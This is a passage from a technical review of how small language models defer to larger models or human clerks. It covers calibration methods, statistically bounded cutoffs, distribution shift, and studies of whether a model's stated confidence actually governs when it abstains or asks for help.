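Recent work with language models mostly trains a softer form of deferral, in which the small model asks a stronger one for help but still gives the final answer. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Seek Help*, trained four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions, with the option of sending requests to a Qwen3 model of 235 billion parameters. A right answer earned 1. The penalty for asking depended on whether the small model could answer alone:

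- If it could, any request cost 1.
- If it could not, each request cost a fraction of 1, set by the maximum number of requests.

A weight β multiplied both penalties. If we ignore the small penalty on hard questions and suppose that the small model answers correctly with probability a when it gets help, asking gives a higher expected reward when the model's chance of succeeding alone is below a / (1 + β). For a = 0.9, that cutoff is 0.9 when β = 0 and 0.5 when β = 0.8. In the experiments, raising β from 0 to 0.8 reduced requests by 0.43 per question and accuracy by 3.3 points.

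After training, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 answered 43.1% of questions correctly, up from 25.8% on its own and about the same as the large model's 42.5%. It requested help much less often on questions it could answer itself. The Llama models requested help more than they needed to, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to underconfidence that developed during training. A 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 ended up requesting almost no help, because it had rarely produced a well-formed request and so was rarely rewarded for one. Zeng and colleagues conclude that such a model first needs supervised examples of requests.

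Their reward also penalised requests that revealed private details they had planted in the questions. As judged by a language model, the two larger Qwen models leaked these details in at most 0.33% of cases. An existing method that always rewrites the question before sending it leaked them in 24 to 35%. An office whose only strong fallback is a commercial service could use such a model to ask whether a reduction for living alone is usually a tax discount or a benefit, without sending the tenant's letter. However, real letters may identify people in ways that planted details don't.

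Kim, Li and Lee (2026), in *Learning to Ask*, first tested small models without any training for this. The models often asked for help more on easy problems than on hard ones, and the advice frequently made their answers worse, partly because the requests left out necessary information. They then trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 in stages, starting with the decision to ask:

1. The model attempts each problem 16 times alone.
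2. If it succeeds at most 12 times, the target is "ask", otherwise "don't ask".
3. The reward is 1 when the model's behaviour matches the target and 0 when it does not.

The developer sets the cutoff, here 12 out of 16 (0.75), before training. The trained model asked for help on about 20% of problems in a moderately hard mathematics set and on 85% of competition problems. In the last stage of training, the model also learns to use the advice. Kim and colleagues warn that rewarding only the final answer in this stage can make the model ask too often, so they keep the original target as the main reward for everything the model writes before it asks. They also criticise SWE-Protégé, a system for software tasks, for penalising every attempt that never consults the expert, even when the small model could have succeeded alone.

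Their target still doesn't depend on whether the advisor can solve the problem. If neither model can, asking only adds cost. *RelayLLM* (2026) uses a different reward for each of three kinds of problem: those the small model can solve alone, those it can solve only with the larger model, and those neither solves. The letter office could do the same with letters it has already run through both models. Where both are wrong, the target would be to defer to the clerk.

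Humans can also answer the model's questions. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), the reward combines the share of the model's questions that were necessary with the share of necessary questions that it asked. A model trained only on database queries also got better at asking questions on software tasks, and one trained only on software tasks got better at asking them on database queries. This is encouraging for an office that receives changing kinds of letters, though sorting letters is less similar to writing database queries than software tasks are.

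### A call token from pretraining

All the methods so far start with an already trained language model. For *LaCy* (2026), Ujváry, Béthune and colleagues at Apple instead trained a 334-million-parameter model from scratch on Wikipedia text, with an added token that means "call a larger model". They argue that a model this small can't store many facts and shouldn't use its capacity trying.

Ujváry and colleagues use the model's loss and a grammar parser to choose the tokens where it should learn to defer. The loss is high wherever the model gave the actual next token a low probability, but this does not always mean a harmful error, because some text has many acceptable continuations. "The" can continue with "cat" or "time", whereas "Mozart was born in" has one right continuation. The parser marks names, dates and similar tokens as factual, which covers about a quarter of the text. The model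 is trained to defer on the 60% of these tokens with the highest loss, or 15% of all tokens, and to predict the rest as usual.

When the trained small model writes a call, a 1-billion-parameter Llama supplies the next token, and the small model then continues writing. In biographies written this way, 22.7% of the factual claims were correct, compared with 15.9% without calls and 19.4 to 21.6% with other ways of choosing which tokens the Llama supplies.

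The point about loss applies to the decision record too, even though no letter office will pretrain a model for this. It is another argument for ignoring how the reasons are worded when deciding whether to defer. *LaCy* also fixes the model's call rate during training at 15% of tokens, regardless of the larger model's knowledge or price.

### When the price changes

If other departments start using the larger model and its price rises from 0.5 to 1.5 per letter, the cutoff should fall from 0.85 to 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. An office that uses a cutoff only has to change that number, but a model that learned when to defer through rewards will keep deferring as if the price were still 0.5 until someone retrains it.

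Reading the probability of the defer label, not just the label, gives back some control over when to defer. With Mozannar and Sontag's loss, a program can recover the model's and the fallback's chances of being right, provided that both are well calibrated, and then set how much higher the fallback's chance must be before it defers. A model trained by reinforcement learning is less likely to allow this, because such training tends to push the probabilities of its actions towards 0 or 1.

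Chandrasekaran's adjustable cutoffs can only add to the deferrals that the model has learned to make. A case that the model itself labels TBD stays TBD however low the cutoffs are, so the office can't reverse those deferrals if fallbacks become more expensive.

The letter office's record has the same weakness if the model writes "unsure" itself, because the program acts on that word whatever the confidence. The developer should therefore train the model to write only "no", "unclear request" or "not entitled", and leave "unsure" to the program, which compares the costs at current prices.

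## Setting the cutoff and bounding the error rate

The office's rule defers a letter to the larger model when the small model's chance of being right is below 0.85. But the model supplies only a confidence value, and training seldom makes that value equal to the true chance. The office therefore corrects the values afterwards, using letters the model has never seen. It set aside 500 letters for this and 1,000 for a final test. The procedure is as follows:

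1. Freeze the model, the prompt and the schema. If any of them changes later, start again.
2. Run the model on the 500 letters and grade its choices.
3. Fit a calibration map, a function that turns each confidence value into a corrected one.
4. Choose the cutoff from the office's costs, from a limit on the error rate, or from the time the clerks have.
5. Run the whole system once on the 1,000 letters and report the result, whatever it is.

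An office that adjusts the cutoff after the last step has used its test letters for choosing, and it needs new ones for testing.

Snowflake's *Measure, Don't Guess* applies a similar procedure to a model that sorts financial complaints into seven categories. After removing near-duplicates, the company used 300 complaints to examine the scores, 300 later ones to choose the cutoff and 3,000 still later ones for the test. It wanted at most 5% errors among the complaints the model sorted itself. With the chosen cutoff, about 0.906, the model sorted 131 of the 300 complaints itself and made 6 errors (4.6%). In the test it sorted 1,524 and made 55 errors (3.6%). A cutoff of 0.8 would have given an error rate of 6.75%. An "error" here means that the model disagreed with the recorded category, which nobody checked independently.

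### Three calibration maps

The common maps are easiest to follow when confidence is written as odds. A confidence of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, and a confidence of 0.5 means odds of 1 to 1.

Temperature scaling has one setting, the temperature T:

corrected confidence = σ(logit(c) / T)

Here logit(c) is ln(c / (1 − c)), the logarithm of the odds, and σ converts it back into a probability. Setting T = 2 halves the logarithm, which takes the square root of the odds. A confidence of 0.9 has odds of 9, which become 3, so the confidence falls to 0.75. A temperature above 1 moves confidences towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves them away from it.

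Platt scaling has two settings, a and b:

corrected confidence = σ(a × logit(c) + b)

The second setting multiplies all the odds by the same number. The table uses a = 0.5 and a multiplier of one third.

| Stated | Temperature scaling, T = 2 | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing step function that best fits the graded letters, without assuming a formula for the curve. Suppose the model is right on 60% of letters at confidence 0.7, 78% at 0.8, 72% at 0.9 and 91% at 0.95. Accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.9, so the method pools those two groups and gives both 0.75, assuming they have equal numbers of letters.

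Because of this flexibility, the office can no longer separate letters at 0.8 from letters at 0.9, so it has fewer possible cutoffs. In Shen's tests, isotonic regression and Platt scaling had similar calibration errors. But isotonic regression reduced an average of 20.2 distinct confidence values to 5.3, and in the worst cases to one, while Platt scaling kept them all. Platt scaling is the better default for an office with 500 letters.

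Temperature scaling and Platt scaling can't correct a confidence of exactly 1, because its odds are infinite and rescaling leaves them infinite. Brom (2026) had this problem when he audited the typed decision models Jev and Laya in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*. Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimal places, and roughly three in four of its answers gave a single option a probability of 1.00, so he left them uncorrected. The letter office's scale avoids the problem by stopping at 0.99.

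### What a correction cannot change

Temperature scaling always gives a higher corrected value to a higher stated one, and so does Platt scaling when a is positive. Suppose the office accepts letters with a stated confidence of at least 0.9. After temperature scaling with T = 2, exactly those letters have a corrected confidence of at least 0.75. Any cutoff on the new scale therefore accepts the same letters as some cutoff on the old one. AUROC depends only on how the letters are ordered by confidence, so it doesn't change. Coverage and risk depend only on which letters the office accepts, so the available combinations of the two stay the same. Shen proves this for every strictly increasing map.

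The correction still helps the office find where 0.85 lies. Brom tested a case where a wrong action is as bad as ten reviews, which puts the cutoff at 0.9. At this cutoff, one Laya model's loss per item was equal to 0.99 reviews with its original probabilities and 0.79 after temperature scaling. When a wrong action was as bad as 100 reviews, the correction lowered the loss from 3.04 to 1.28.

Temperature scaling can change the order of the letters by confidence if the developer applies it to the scores of all the options before the softmax. Suppose one letter has probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 for two units, and another has 0.55 for one unit and 0.15 for each of three others. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, so the top values become 0.69 and 0.82, and the second letter now ranks above the first. With one Laya model and a strict target, Brom's program accepted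 180 items per 1,000 before temperature scaling and 277 after. The office should therefore apply the temperature before choosing the cutoff.

Temperature scaling also can't calibrate some small models. If a model always states a confidence above 0.5, its odds are always above 1, and so is any root of them, so the corrected confidence stays above 0.5 at any temperature. The ECE is at least the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so if the model is right less than half the time, its ECE will stay above 0.5 minus its accuracy.

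The smallest Qwen2.5 model got 22.4% of TruthfulQA right, so its ECE after temperature scaling had to be above 0.276. Shen measured 0.283. Platt scaling reduced it to 0.060 because it multiplies the odds by a factor that can bring confidence below 50%. In eight of the 22 pairings of model and question set, the best temperature was at the upper limit of the search. According to the abstract, the ECE in all eight is within one percentage point of the theoretical floor, but in the results table only five are that close and the other three are 1.5 to 3 points above it.

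### From a measured error rate to a bound

Suppose the office promises the council that at most 5% of the letters the model sorts itself will go to the wrong unit. If the office chooses the lowest cutoff with a measured error rate of at most 5% on the 500 letters, it will break that promise about half the time. The measured rate at that cutoff only just meets the target, so the true rate is about as likely to be above 5% as below it.

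Brom drew thousands of calibration samples from sets of graded items and checked the true error rate of each chosen cutoff on the whole set. In his main comparison, wherever the target was hard enough to matter, the obvious method chose a cutoff whose error rate exceeded the target in 39 to 53% of the samples. In 147 of all 190 evaluations, this happened in more than the allowed 5% of samples.

The Clopper–Pearson bound accounts for the possibility that a model made few errors on a sample by luck. Suppose the office fixed its cutoff in advance, and the model made no errors on the n letters above it. If the true risk were 10%, the chance of seeing no errors would be 0.9ⁿ. For 28 letters this is 5.2%, and for 29 it is 4.7%. So with 29 letters and no errors, the office can state with 95% confidence that the risk is at most 10%.

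If it instead tries 20 cutoffs and keeps the best, it has 20 chances to be lucky. The simplest remedy is to divide the allowed 5% by 20, which leaves 0.25% for each cutoff. Then 0.9ⁿ must be at most 0.0025, which takes 57 letters. Each error raises the number:

| Errors among the accepted letters | Letters needed, one fixed cutoff | Letters needed, best of 20 cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 57 |
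| 1 | 46 | 79 |
| 2 | 61 | 98 |

*I-CALM* (2026) makes the same point about confidence intervals, which lose their guarantee if a developer computes one for each cutoff separately and then picks a cutoff. It compares the division method with a less wasteful one that tests the cutoffs in a fixed order. Brom uses a version of this called Learn then Test. The office starts with the strictest cutoff and calculates the probability of seeing so few errors if the true risk were 5%. If that probability is at most 5%, the cutoff passes and the office tests the next one. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last cutoff that passed.

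| Cutoff | Letters accepted out of 500 | Errors | Chance of so few errors at 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 120 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 0.95 | 210 | 4 | 1.9% |
| 0.9 | 290 | 9 | 8.2% |
| 0.8 | 360 | 17 | 47% |

With these invented counts, the office keeps a cutoff of 0.95, and the model decides 42% of the letters. The obvious method would have given a cutoff of 0.8, where the measured error rate is 4.7%, and the model would have decided 72%. Dividing the 5% among the ten levels of the scale would have left 0.5% for each, and no cutoff would have passed.

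The fixed order needs no such division. The office can end up with a bad cutoff only if the first bad one on the list passes its test, which happens in at most 5% of samples. A level with fewer than 59 letters can't pass at this target even without errors, so the office skips it. The guarantee also requires the office to fix the list of cutoffs before it grades the letters. The ten levels of the confidence scale meet this requirement. The office can fit Platt scaling on the same 500 letters because the scaling doesn't change the order of the levels. Isotonic regression uses the grades to decide which levels to merge, so Shen's proof doesn't cover it.

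The final test involves only one cutoff. If the office's cutoff accepts 420 of the 1,000 test letters and 10 of those are wrong, the measured risk is 2.4% and the 95% upper bound is about 4%.

Learn then Test's guarantee held in all 190 of Brom's evaluations, but the models decided fewer cases. Jev decided an average of 478 cases per 1,000 with Learn then Test, compared with 659 with the obvious method. Fine-tuned Laya models averaged 652 compared with 737, and Laya as released averaged 89 compared with 277.

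The bound is for an office that has to promise someone an error rate. An office that only wants to keep its costs down should use the cost rule with corrected confidence, because the extra reviews needed to meet a bound can cost more than the errors they prevent. With a fine-tuned Laya and a target of 99% accuracy, a closely related rule needed about 14 extra reviews for each error it prevented. In the letter office, 14 reviews by a clerk cost 35 units, while a misdirected letter costs 10.

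### Shen's eleven models

Shen applied this kind of certificate to the eleven small models he had run on a laptop. He tested each model on 1,271 science questions from ARC-Challenge and 617 questions from TruthfulQA, after using 200 questions from each set for calibration. He divided the allowed 5% by the number of distinct confidence values, which averaged about 20.

He first had to shuffle the answer options in TruthfulQA. In the version he used, the right answer came first in all 817 questions, so a program that always picked the first option would have scored 100%. After the shuffle, the same program scored 24.8%.

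Ten of the models followed the required format in more than 96% of their responses. The exception, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, did so in only 27.7%, although a more lenient parser recovered a confidence from 71.6%. A decoding mask would have prevented most of these failures but wouldn't have made the stated confidence more informative. Models of every size stated similarly high confidence, and the AUROC never exceeded 0.66.

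At a permitted risk of 20%, three of the 22 pairings received a certificate:

| Model and questions | Errors if it decides everything | Coverage at the certified cutoff | Errors among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, ARC-Challenge | 8.2% | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ARC-Challenge | 12.1% | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, TruthfulQA | 21.5% | 43.6% | 14.2% |

In the first two rows, the model would have met the limit without deferring any questions. Deferral brought a model's error rate from above 20% to below it only on TruthfulQA, where the model had to defer more than half of the questions.

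No pairing received a certificate at a permitted risk of 10%, partly because the calibration sets were small. With 200 accepted questions and 20 possible cutoffs, a model can make at most 8 errors and still pass. The largest Qwen model was wrong on 8.2% of the ARC test questions, so it would make about 16 errors on average. It would need roughly 2,000 calibration questions for an even chance of passing. At a permitted risk of 20%, the limit is 24 errors. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 was wrong on 10.8% of the ARC test questions and would make about 22 errors on average, so it may have failed to get a certificate by chance.

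Shen prompted these models to state a confidence but did not train them to do so. He also did not use their token probabilities, which ranked answers better than stated confidence in Cook and Song's comparison. Training can change the ranking considerably. Wang and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 with the RLCR reward and got an average AUROC of 0.82 on eight mathematics tests, or 0.86 when their supervised stage came first. The supervised stage also raised the effective number of confidence values from about 7 to 49, which gives an office more cutoffs to choose from. On unfamiliar subjects, however, the AUROC was only 0.69 and 0.71. A trained model would still need enough calibration questions, and because Wang's models did not answer Shen's questions, we don't know whether one of this size would pass at 10%.

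### A probability of 1.00

TypeSafe AI writes that outcomes to which Jev gives a probability of 1.0 should occur 100% of the time, and that such rates describe groups of predictions. Brom tested this on voice assistant requests from the MASSIVE dataset, where Jev had to pick the user's intent from five options. Of the answers to which Jev gave a probability of 1.00, 724 of 728 were right in Portuguese and 776 of 780 in English.

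For Portuguese, this is 99.45%, with a 95% interval from 98.60% to 99.85%, so the claim is false if taken literally. However, Jev rounds, so 1.00 can mean anything from 0.995 upwards, which is compatible with the results. An office that treats 1.00 as certainty would still have acted on eight wrong answers, and raising the cutoff couldn't have caught them because 1.00 is the maximum.

Typos could also change decisions to which a model had assigned a high probability. Brom searched for the most damaging typo in each of 200 Portuguese requests, and that one typo changed a fine-tuned Laya's decision in 27.5% of them. Among the decisions that typos changed, the model's median probability for its original choice had been 0.9999.

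### When the cutoff meets different letters

All these guarantees assume that future letters resemble the calibration letters. Brom tested this assumption on new requests from other parts of the same dataset. The accuracy of one fine-tuned Laya fell only from 97.5% to 96.5%, but cutoffs from Learn then Test now failed to deliver the guaranteed 99% accuracy in 30% of the samples.

Ordinary typing errors had a larger effect. He chose cutoffs on clean text to guarantee 95% accuracy, then added either typos alone or a mixture of typos, missing accents and missing punctuation. The guarantee failed in 11 of 12 conditions for the fine-tuned Laya and in 9 of 12 for Jev. The letter office should therefore calibrate on letters as they arrive, without correcting the spelling. It can also add typing errors to the training letters. This raised Laya's accuracy on noisy Portuguese text from 93.0% to 94.6%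 with no loss on clean text.

A cutoff chosen on one task can fail on another. Shen chose cutoffs that kept five models to at most 20% errors on ARC, then applied them to TruthfulQA. All five models exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Fitting a temperature for each task reduced the excess for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma from 12.6 points to 0.9. It did not help the 8-billion-parameter Llama, which stayed about 30 points over because its confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. The temperatures also did not transfer between models. The average ECE was 0.157 with one shared temperature, 0.155 with one per task, and 0.072 with one for each combination of model and task.

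Applying a cutoff to a new language can also raise the error rate or reduce the share of cases the model accepts. In *XDecideBench*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) fitted cutoffs on English examples to allow 5% errors, then applied them to eleven other languages. On XNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the six models they could assess had error rates of 2.3 to 5.1% in English but 7.8 to 12.4% in German and French. On MASSIVE, the error rates mostly stayed near the target, but the models accepted fewer cases. One model, Jev, accepted 46.8% of the English requests but only 10.8% of the Swahili ones.

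Brom also used MASSIVE, but found that Jev, with a cutoff set on English, met a 95% accuracy target in only 8 of 51 other language versions. The difference probably comes from the number of options. Šuppa and Kopčan offered all 60 intents, so the English cutoff was strict, and many of the harder requests in other languages fell below it. With Brom's five options, Jev met the target in English while accepting more than 99% of the requests, so the cutoff filtered out almost nothing in other languages. Its English accuracy was only 1.2 points above the target, and it missed the target in every language where accuracy fell by at least that much. Jev's ECE stayed between 0.009 and 0.030 in all of them, so the office would not have detected the problem by checking ECE in each language.

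If the letter office receives many letters in Polish, it should grade some of them and check the cutoff on them separately. Until it has graded enough, it can send Polish letters to a clerk who reads Polish.

### Separate cutoffs for different answers

A single cutoff can also be wrong for some answers within one task. *Improving Cascade Routing for Structured Attribute Generation with Heterogeneous Confidence* (Mansoori, Scarinci and colleagues, 2026) studies a system at Amazon that fills in product details such as size or material. A fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters either writes a value or answers "abstain", meaning that no valid value can be given. "Abstain" is an answer, like the letter office's "none of these", and a person had labelled when it was correct. The fallback model has 235 billion parameters.

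The small model's confidence was the average log probability of its answer's tokens. This measure had an AUROC of 0.74 for detecting wrong values and 0.72 for detecting wrong "abstain" answers. The small model's "abstain" answers were right 88% of the time, compared with only 39% for the large model running alone, so sending the doubtful ones to the large model would not have been worthwhile.

A score also meant different things for different kinds of detail. The same cutoff would have deferred about 14% of yes-or-no values but 48% of free-text values. Mansoori and colleagues therefore kept all "abstain" answers and gave each kind of detail its own cutoff.

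| Policy | Share deferred | Values that were right | Cost against the small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 0% | 79.1% | 1.0 |
| One cutoff for all answers | 28.4% | 81.2% | 6.3 |
| One cutoff for values, "abstain" kept | 26.4% | 81.7% | 6.0 |
| A cutoff for each kind of value, "abstain" kept | 19.3% | 81.5% | 4.6 |

The separate cutoffs cost about a quarter less than a single cutoff for values. The system still cost 4.6 times as much as the small model alone and raised the share of correct values by only 2.3 percentage points. It also found 86.2% of the values it should have found, down from 90.2%.

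The letter office can follow this example for "none of these" if the model is usually right when it gives that answer and the fallback is no better. It should be careful about giving every unit its own cutoff. Brom tried this for 59 intents with about 17 calibration items each. At a target of 99%, cutoffs based on measured rates missed the target in 34 to 85% of his trials, and no items passed the cutoffs based on a bound. With 500 letters, the office has an average of 100 for each of its five answers, and fewer above any cutoff.

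### When the clerks' time sets the cutoff

Suppose the office receives 200 letters a day and its clerks can check 40. It can set the confidence cutoff so that 20% of recent letters fall below it. Mansoori and colleagues set their cutoffs this way, aiming to defer about 20% of the values of each kind.

The number of deferrals will still vary from day to day. With 200 letters and a 20% chance of deferring each one, most days will bring between 29 and 51 deferrals. The office could instead wait until the end of the day and defer the 40 letters with the lowest confidence, but that would delay every letter. The ten-level scale may also be too coarse. If 12% of letters have a stated confidence below 0.8 and 27% have one below 0.9, no cutoff defers 20%, and the program needs the read-out confidence to rank the letters whose stated confidence is 0.8.

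The review workload can also change with the mix of letters. Snowflake's cutoff sent 56% of the complaints to review when the company chose it and 49% in the later test, where credit-reporting complaints were much more common. For 10,000 complaints, that is about 700 fewer reviews. An office with a fixed number of clerks should regularly recompute its cutoff from recent letters, which don't need to be labeled.

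When the office fixes the workload, it can't also choose the risk and has to measure it. If the model decides 800 of the 1,000 test letters and gets 64 wrong, the risk is 8%, with an upper bound of just under 10%. If that is too high, the office needs more clerk time or a better model, because any stricter cutoff would defer more letters than the clerks can check.

Clerks with limited time should first check the letters with the highest expected loss, which aren't always those with the lowest confidence. Suppose misdirecting a letter with a legal deadline causes a loss of 30 units, compared with 10 for an ordinary letter. A letter with a deadline at a confidence of 0.9 has an expected loss of 3, and an ordinary letter at 0.75 has an expected loss of 2.5, so the clerk should check the letter with the deadline first.

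Spare capacity justifies deferring more letters only if the fallback is more accurate on them than the small model. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) tested deferral at four shares fixed in advance. The larger model was right on 87.5% of the test prompts and the small one on 92.7%, and the paper claims no improvement from deferring. In the letter office, asking a clerk at the normal price is worthwhile only when the model's confidence is below 0.73. If the office pays the clerks anyway and they would otherwise be idle, a check adds almost no cost, and the same rule justifies deferring every letter on which the model's confidence is below 0.98, the clerks' accuracy.

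## Testing whether stated confidence governs behaviour

In the letter office, a program compares the model's confidence with a cutoff, so the confidence decides which uncertain letters go to a clerk. Other systems leave this to the model. It may write "unsure" itself, or stop in the middle of a task to ask a larger model for help. The developer of such a system needs to know whether the model acts on the confidence it states. Three claims are easy to confuse here:

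- Confidence predicts correctness. Letters at 0.9 turn out right more often than letters at 0.6.
- Confidence predicts deferral. The model defers letters at 0.6 more often than letters at 0.9.
- Confidence causes deferral. If the confidence changes and nothing else does, the deferrals change too.

ECE, the Brier score and AUROC, as the office computes them, test only the first claim. Suppose the model states perfectly calibrated confidence but defers every letter longer than a page. If long letters are no harder than short ones, its confidence does not predict which letters it will defer. If long letters are harder, and the model has learned separately to give them low confidence and to defer them, its confidence predicts deferral without causing it. Retraining the confidence would then improve these scores, but the model would still defer the same letters.

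### Four phases with the same thousand questions

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, by Kumaran and four colleagues, tests the second and third claims. The models were GPT-4o, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen and a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek. Each answered 1,000 factual questions with four options, in up to four phases:

1. The model answers with no way to abstain. The researchers record the probability of the answer's token, corrected by temperature scaling. In a separate run, they show the model its answer and ask for one of ten verbal confidence classes.
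2. The model gets the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.
3. The researchers alter Gemma's internal state while it answers half of these questions, again with the option to abstain.
4. The researchers tell the model to abstain whenever its confidence is below a cutoff, which they vary from 0 to 100%.

In the second phase, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Its token probability from the first phase predicted abstention with a standardised effect of 0.99, about ten times that of the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia. An increase of 0.1 in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points.

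Confidence still explained little about when GPT-4o abstained. McFadden's pseudo-R² was 0.106, where 0 means confidence predicts abstention no better than the overall abstention rate does and 1 means it predicts abstention perfectly. The models also differed in how much confidence they needed to answer. GPT-4o abstained half the time at a confidence of 77%, DeepSeek at 74%, Qwen at 68% and Gemma at 38%.

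The third phase used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal state as it processes a question. Kumaran and colleagues took 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak, and used the difference between the two sets' average internal states as the vector. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions. Adding the vector at full strength cut this to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised abstention to 66.5%. Accuracy on the answered questions was 53.7% with the vector added and 59.2% with it subtracted.

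This is good evidence that something inside the model drives abstention, but it is less clear that this is confidence. The vector came from questions that differed in how strongly Gemma preferred answering to abstaining, so it may encode a tendency to abstain as well as confidence in the answer. The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real answers. But that measure includes the probability of the abstain option, which is nearly the outcome itself, so we should expect a large share. This phase also did not test stated confidence, because the vector came from token probabilities.

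In the fourth phase, GPT-4o's abstentions depended about equally on the instructed cutoff and on its confidence from the first phase, with standardised effects of 1.03 and 1.09. At a confidence of 80%, it abstained half the time when the cutoff was about 46%, although applying the cutoff literally would have meant answering. Gemma mostly ignored the original instruction, abstaining on fewer than 5% of questions at cutoffs below 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used one that made Gemma abstain every time at a cutoff of 100%.

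This phase also shows why the first phase had no option to abstain. When the researchers used the confidence GPT-4o had while following the cutoff instruction, that confidence had a correlation of −0.91 with abstention, while the cutoff had a correlation of only 0.11. The instruction had already affected GPT-4o's confidence, so the confidence could not serve as an independent cause of the decision.

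### What stated confidence adds

Stated confidence was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, but adding either measure to the other improved the prediction of abstention. The last two columns show the increase in pseudo-R² in the second phase.

| Model | AUROC for correctness, stated | AUROC for correctness, token | Gain from adding stated | Gain from adding token |
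|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27B | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.064 | 0.031 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.061 | 0.067 |
| DeepSeek, 671B | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.043 | 0.087 |
| Qwen, 80B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.035 | 0.031 |

The stated confidence cannot have caused these abstentions, because it came from a separate run and was not in the input when the model chose whether to abstain. More likely, the stated confidence and the choice both depend on the same internal state.

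*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence predicts its later behaviour better than it predicts correctness. Each model first answered and stated its confidence, without knowing that it would later have to choose between standing by the answer and withholding it. Across eight models, the AUROC of stated confidence was on average 0.16 higher for predicting this choice than for predicting correctness. For token probability, the average difference was close to zero.

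A difference like this proves little on its own, because if a model withholds every answer below 0.7, its confidence predicts that behaviour perfectly, while even a true probability predicts imperfectly whether a single answer is right. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for. In the four models that did not reason before answering, the remainder predicted whether the model would withhold its answer (median AUROC 0.64) but not whether the answer was right (0.49). This analysis assumes that token probability captures most of the model's evidence about correctness. The assumption is weaker for reasoning models, where stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability did in four of seven comparisons.

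The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 seemed to settle whether to withhold its answer before it had seen the question about withholding. From the model's internal state just after the answer, a simple classifier predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. From its state at the end of the original question, before it had answered, the AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.53. Steering the model along the part of the stated-confidence direction not shared with token probability also changed how often it withheld answers. Pushing towards low confidence clearly raised the rate. Pushing towards high confidence had less effect, perhaps because the model withheld only about 15% of its answers to begin with.

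So a confidence of 0.9 may be better evidence that the model would stick to its choice than that the choice is right. If the model's confidence and deferrals agree almost perfectly, the model is consistent, but the office still needs graded letters to find out whether the confidence or the deferrals are useful.

### Asking for help at a guaranteed loss

A model that defers when it is unsure may still ignore the penalties for deferring. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters with reasoning switched off. For each of 2,291 multiple-choice questions, a model could answer or consult an expert. A right answer from either the model or the expert earned 1 point, and a wrong one earned 0. The prompt stated the expert's accuracy, a fee and a penalty for waiting, and the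 researchers tried 54 combinations of these.

At the highest waiting penalty, 1.5 points, a right answer from the expert earned at most −0.5. A wrong answer from the model itself earned 0, so asking always scored worse than answering, whatever the model's confidence. The seven models still asked in 20.8% to 94.1% of cases. In a wider test of 46 models with the same penalty, 28 asked at a rate clearly above 5%, and 16 asked in more than half of cases.

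The models asked the expert more often when they were less confident. With no waiting penalty, they asked on 38.3% to 97.9% of the questions where they were least confident and on 0% to 52.0% of those where they were most confident. The terms of the consultation had much less effect. Under the cost rule, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased requests by 42 to 72 percentage points, but the change was between −4.3 and +5.6 percentage points. A waiting penalty of 0.1 points made four of the models ask more often, by 12 to 14 percentage points. In five models, adding only the statement that the expert replies after 0 seconds, with no points at stake, increased requests by 0.7 to 23 percentage points.

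The models could compare numbers, picking the larger of two at least 98.5% of the time. They picked the better action in only 58.5% to 69.0% of cases when given the accuracies and the cost, and in 83.4% to 99.7% when given both expected scores. But when You and colleagues put a table of scores into the prompt for real questions, three models' own answers became less accurate, by 5.6 to 35.6 points in the original version of the task. A developer who explains the scores in the prompt may therefore make the model worse at its main task.

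The researchers fine-tuned three models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters on 800 questions with varying accuracies and costs. On new questions with similar terms, this reduced regret, the expected score lost through bad decisions, by 59% to 87%. But it also made the models less consistent. When three sets of terms gave the same expected score for asking, the models' decisions disagreed in 11% to 31% of cases, up from 5% to 10%. This is less alarming than it sounds, because a model that ignores the terms is perfectly consistent. Still, an office that reworded a price without changing it could see the model defer in different cases.

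Having a program decide when to consult a stronger model also worked. Eight models answered trivia questions and could consult a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. With all answers held fixed, a program applying the cost rule earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own decisions did. A program that used only each model's average accuracy did just as well as one that used its confidence in each question, so the gain came from responding to the cost. The costs varied so widely that, at many of them, the better action was the same for nearly every question. The test therefore provides little evidence about the value of confidence near the cutoff.

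### When the penalty for an error rises

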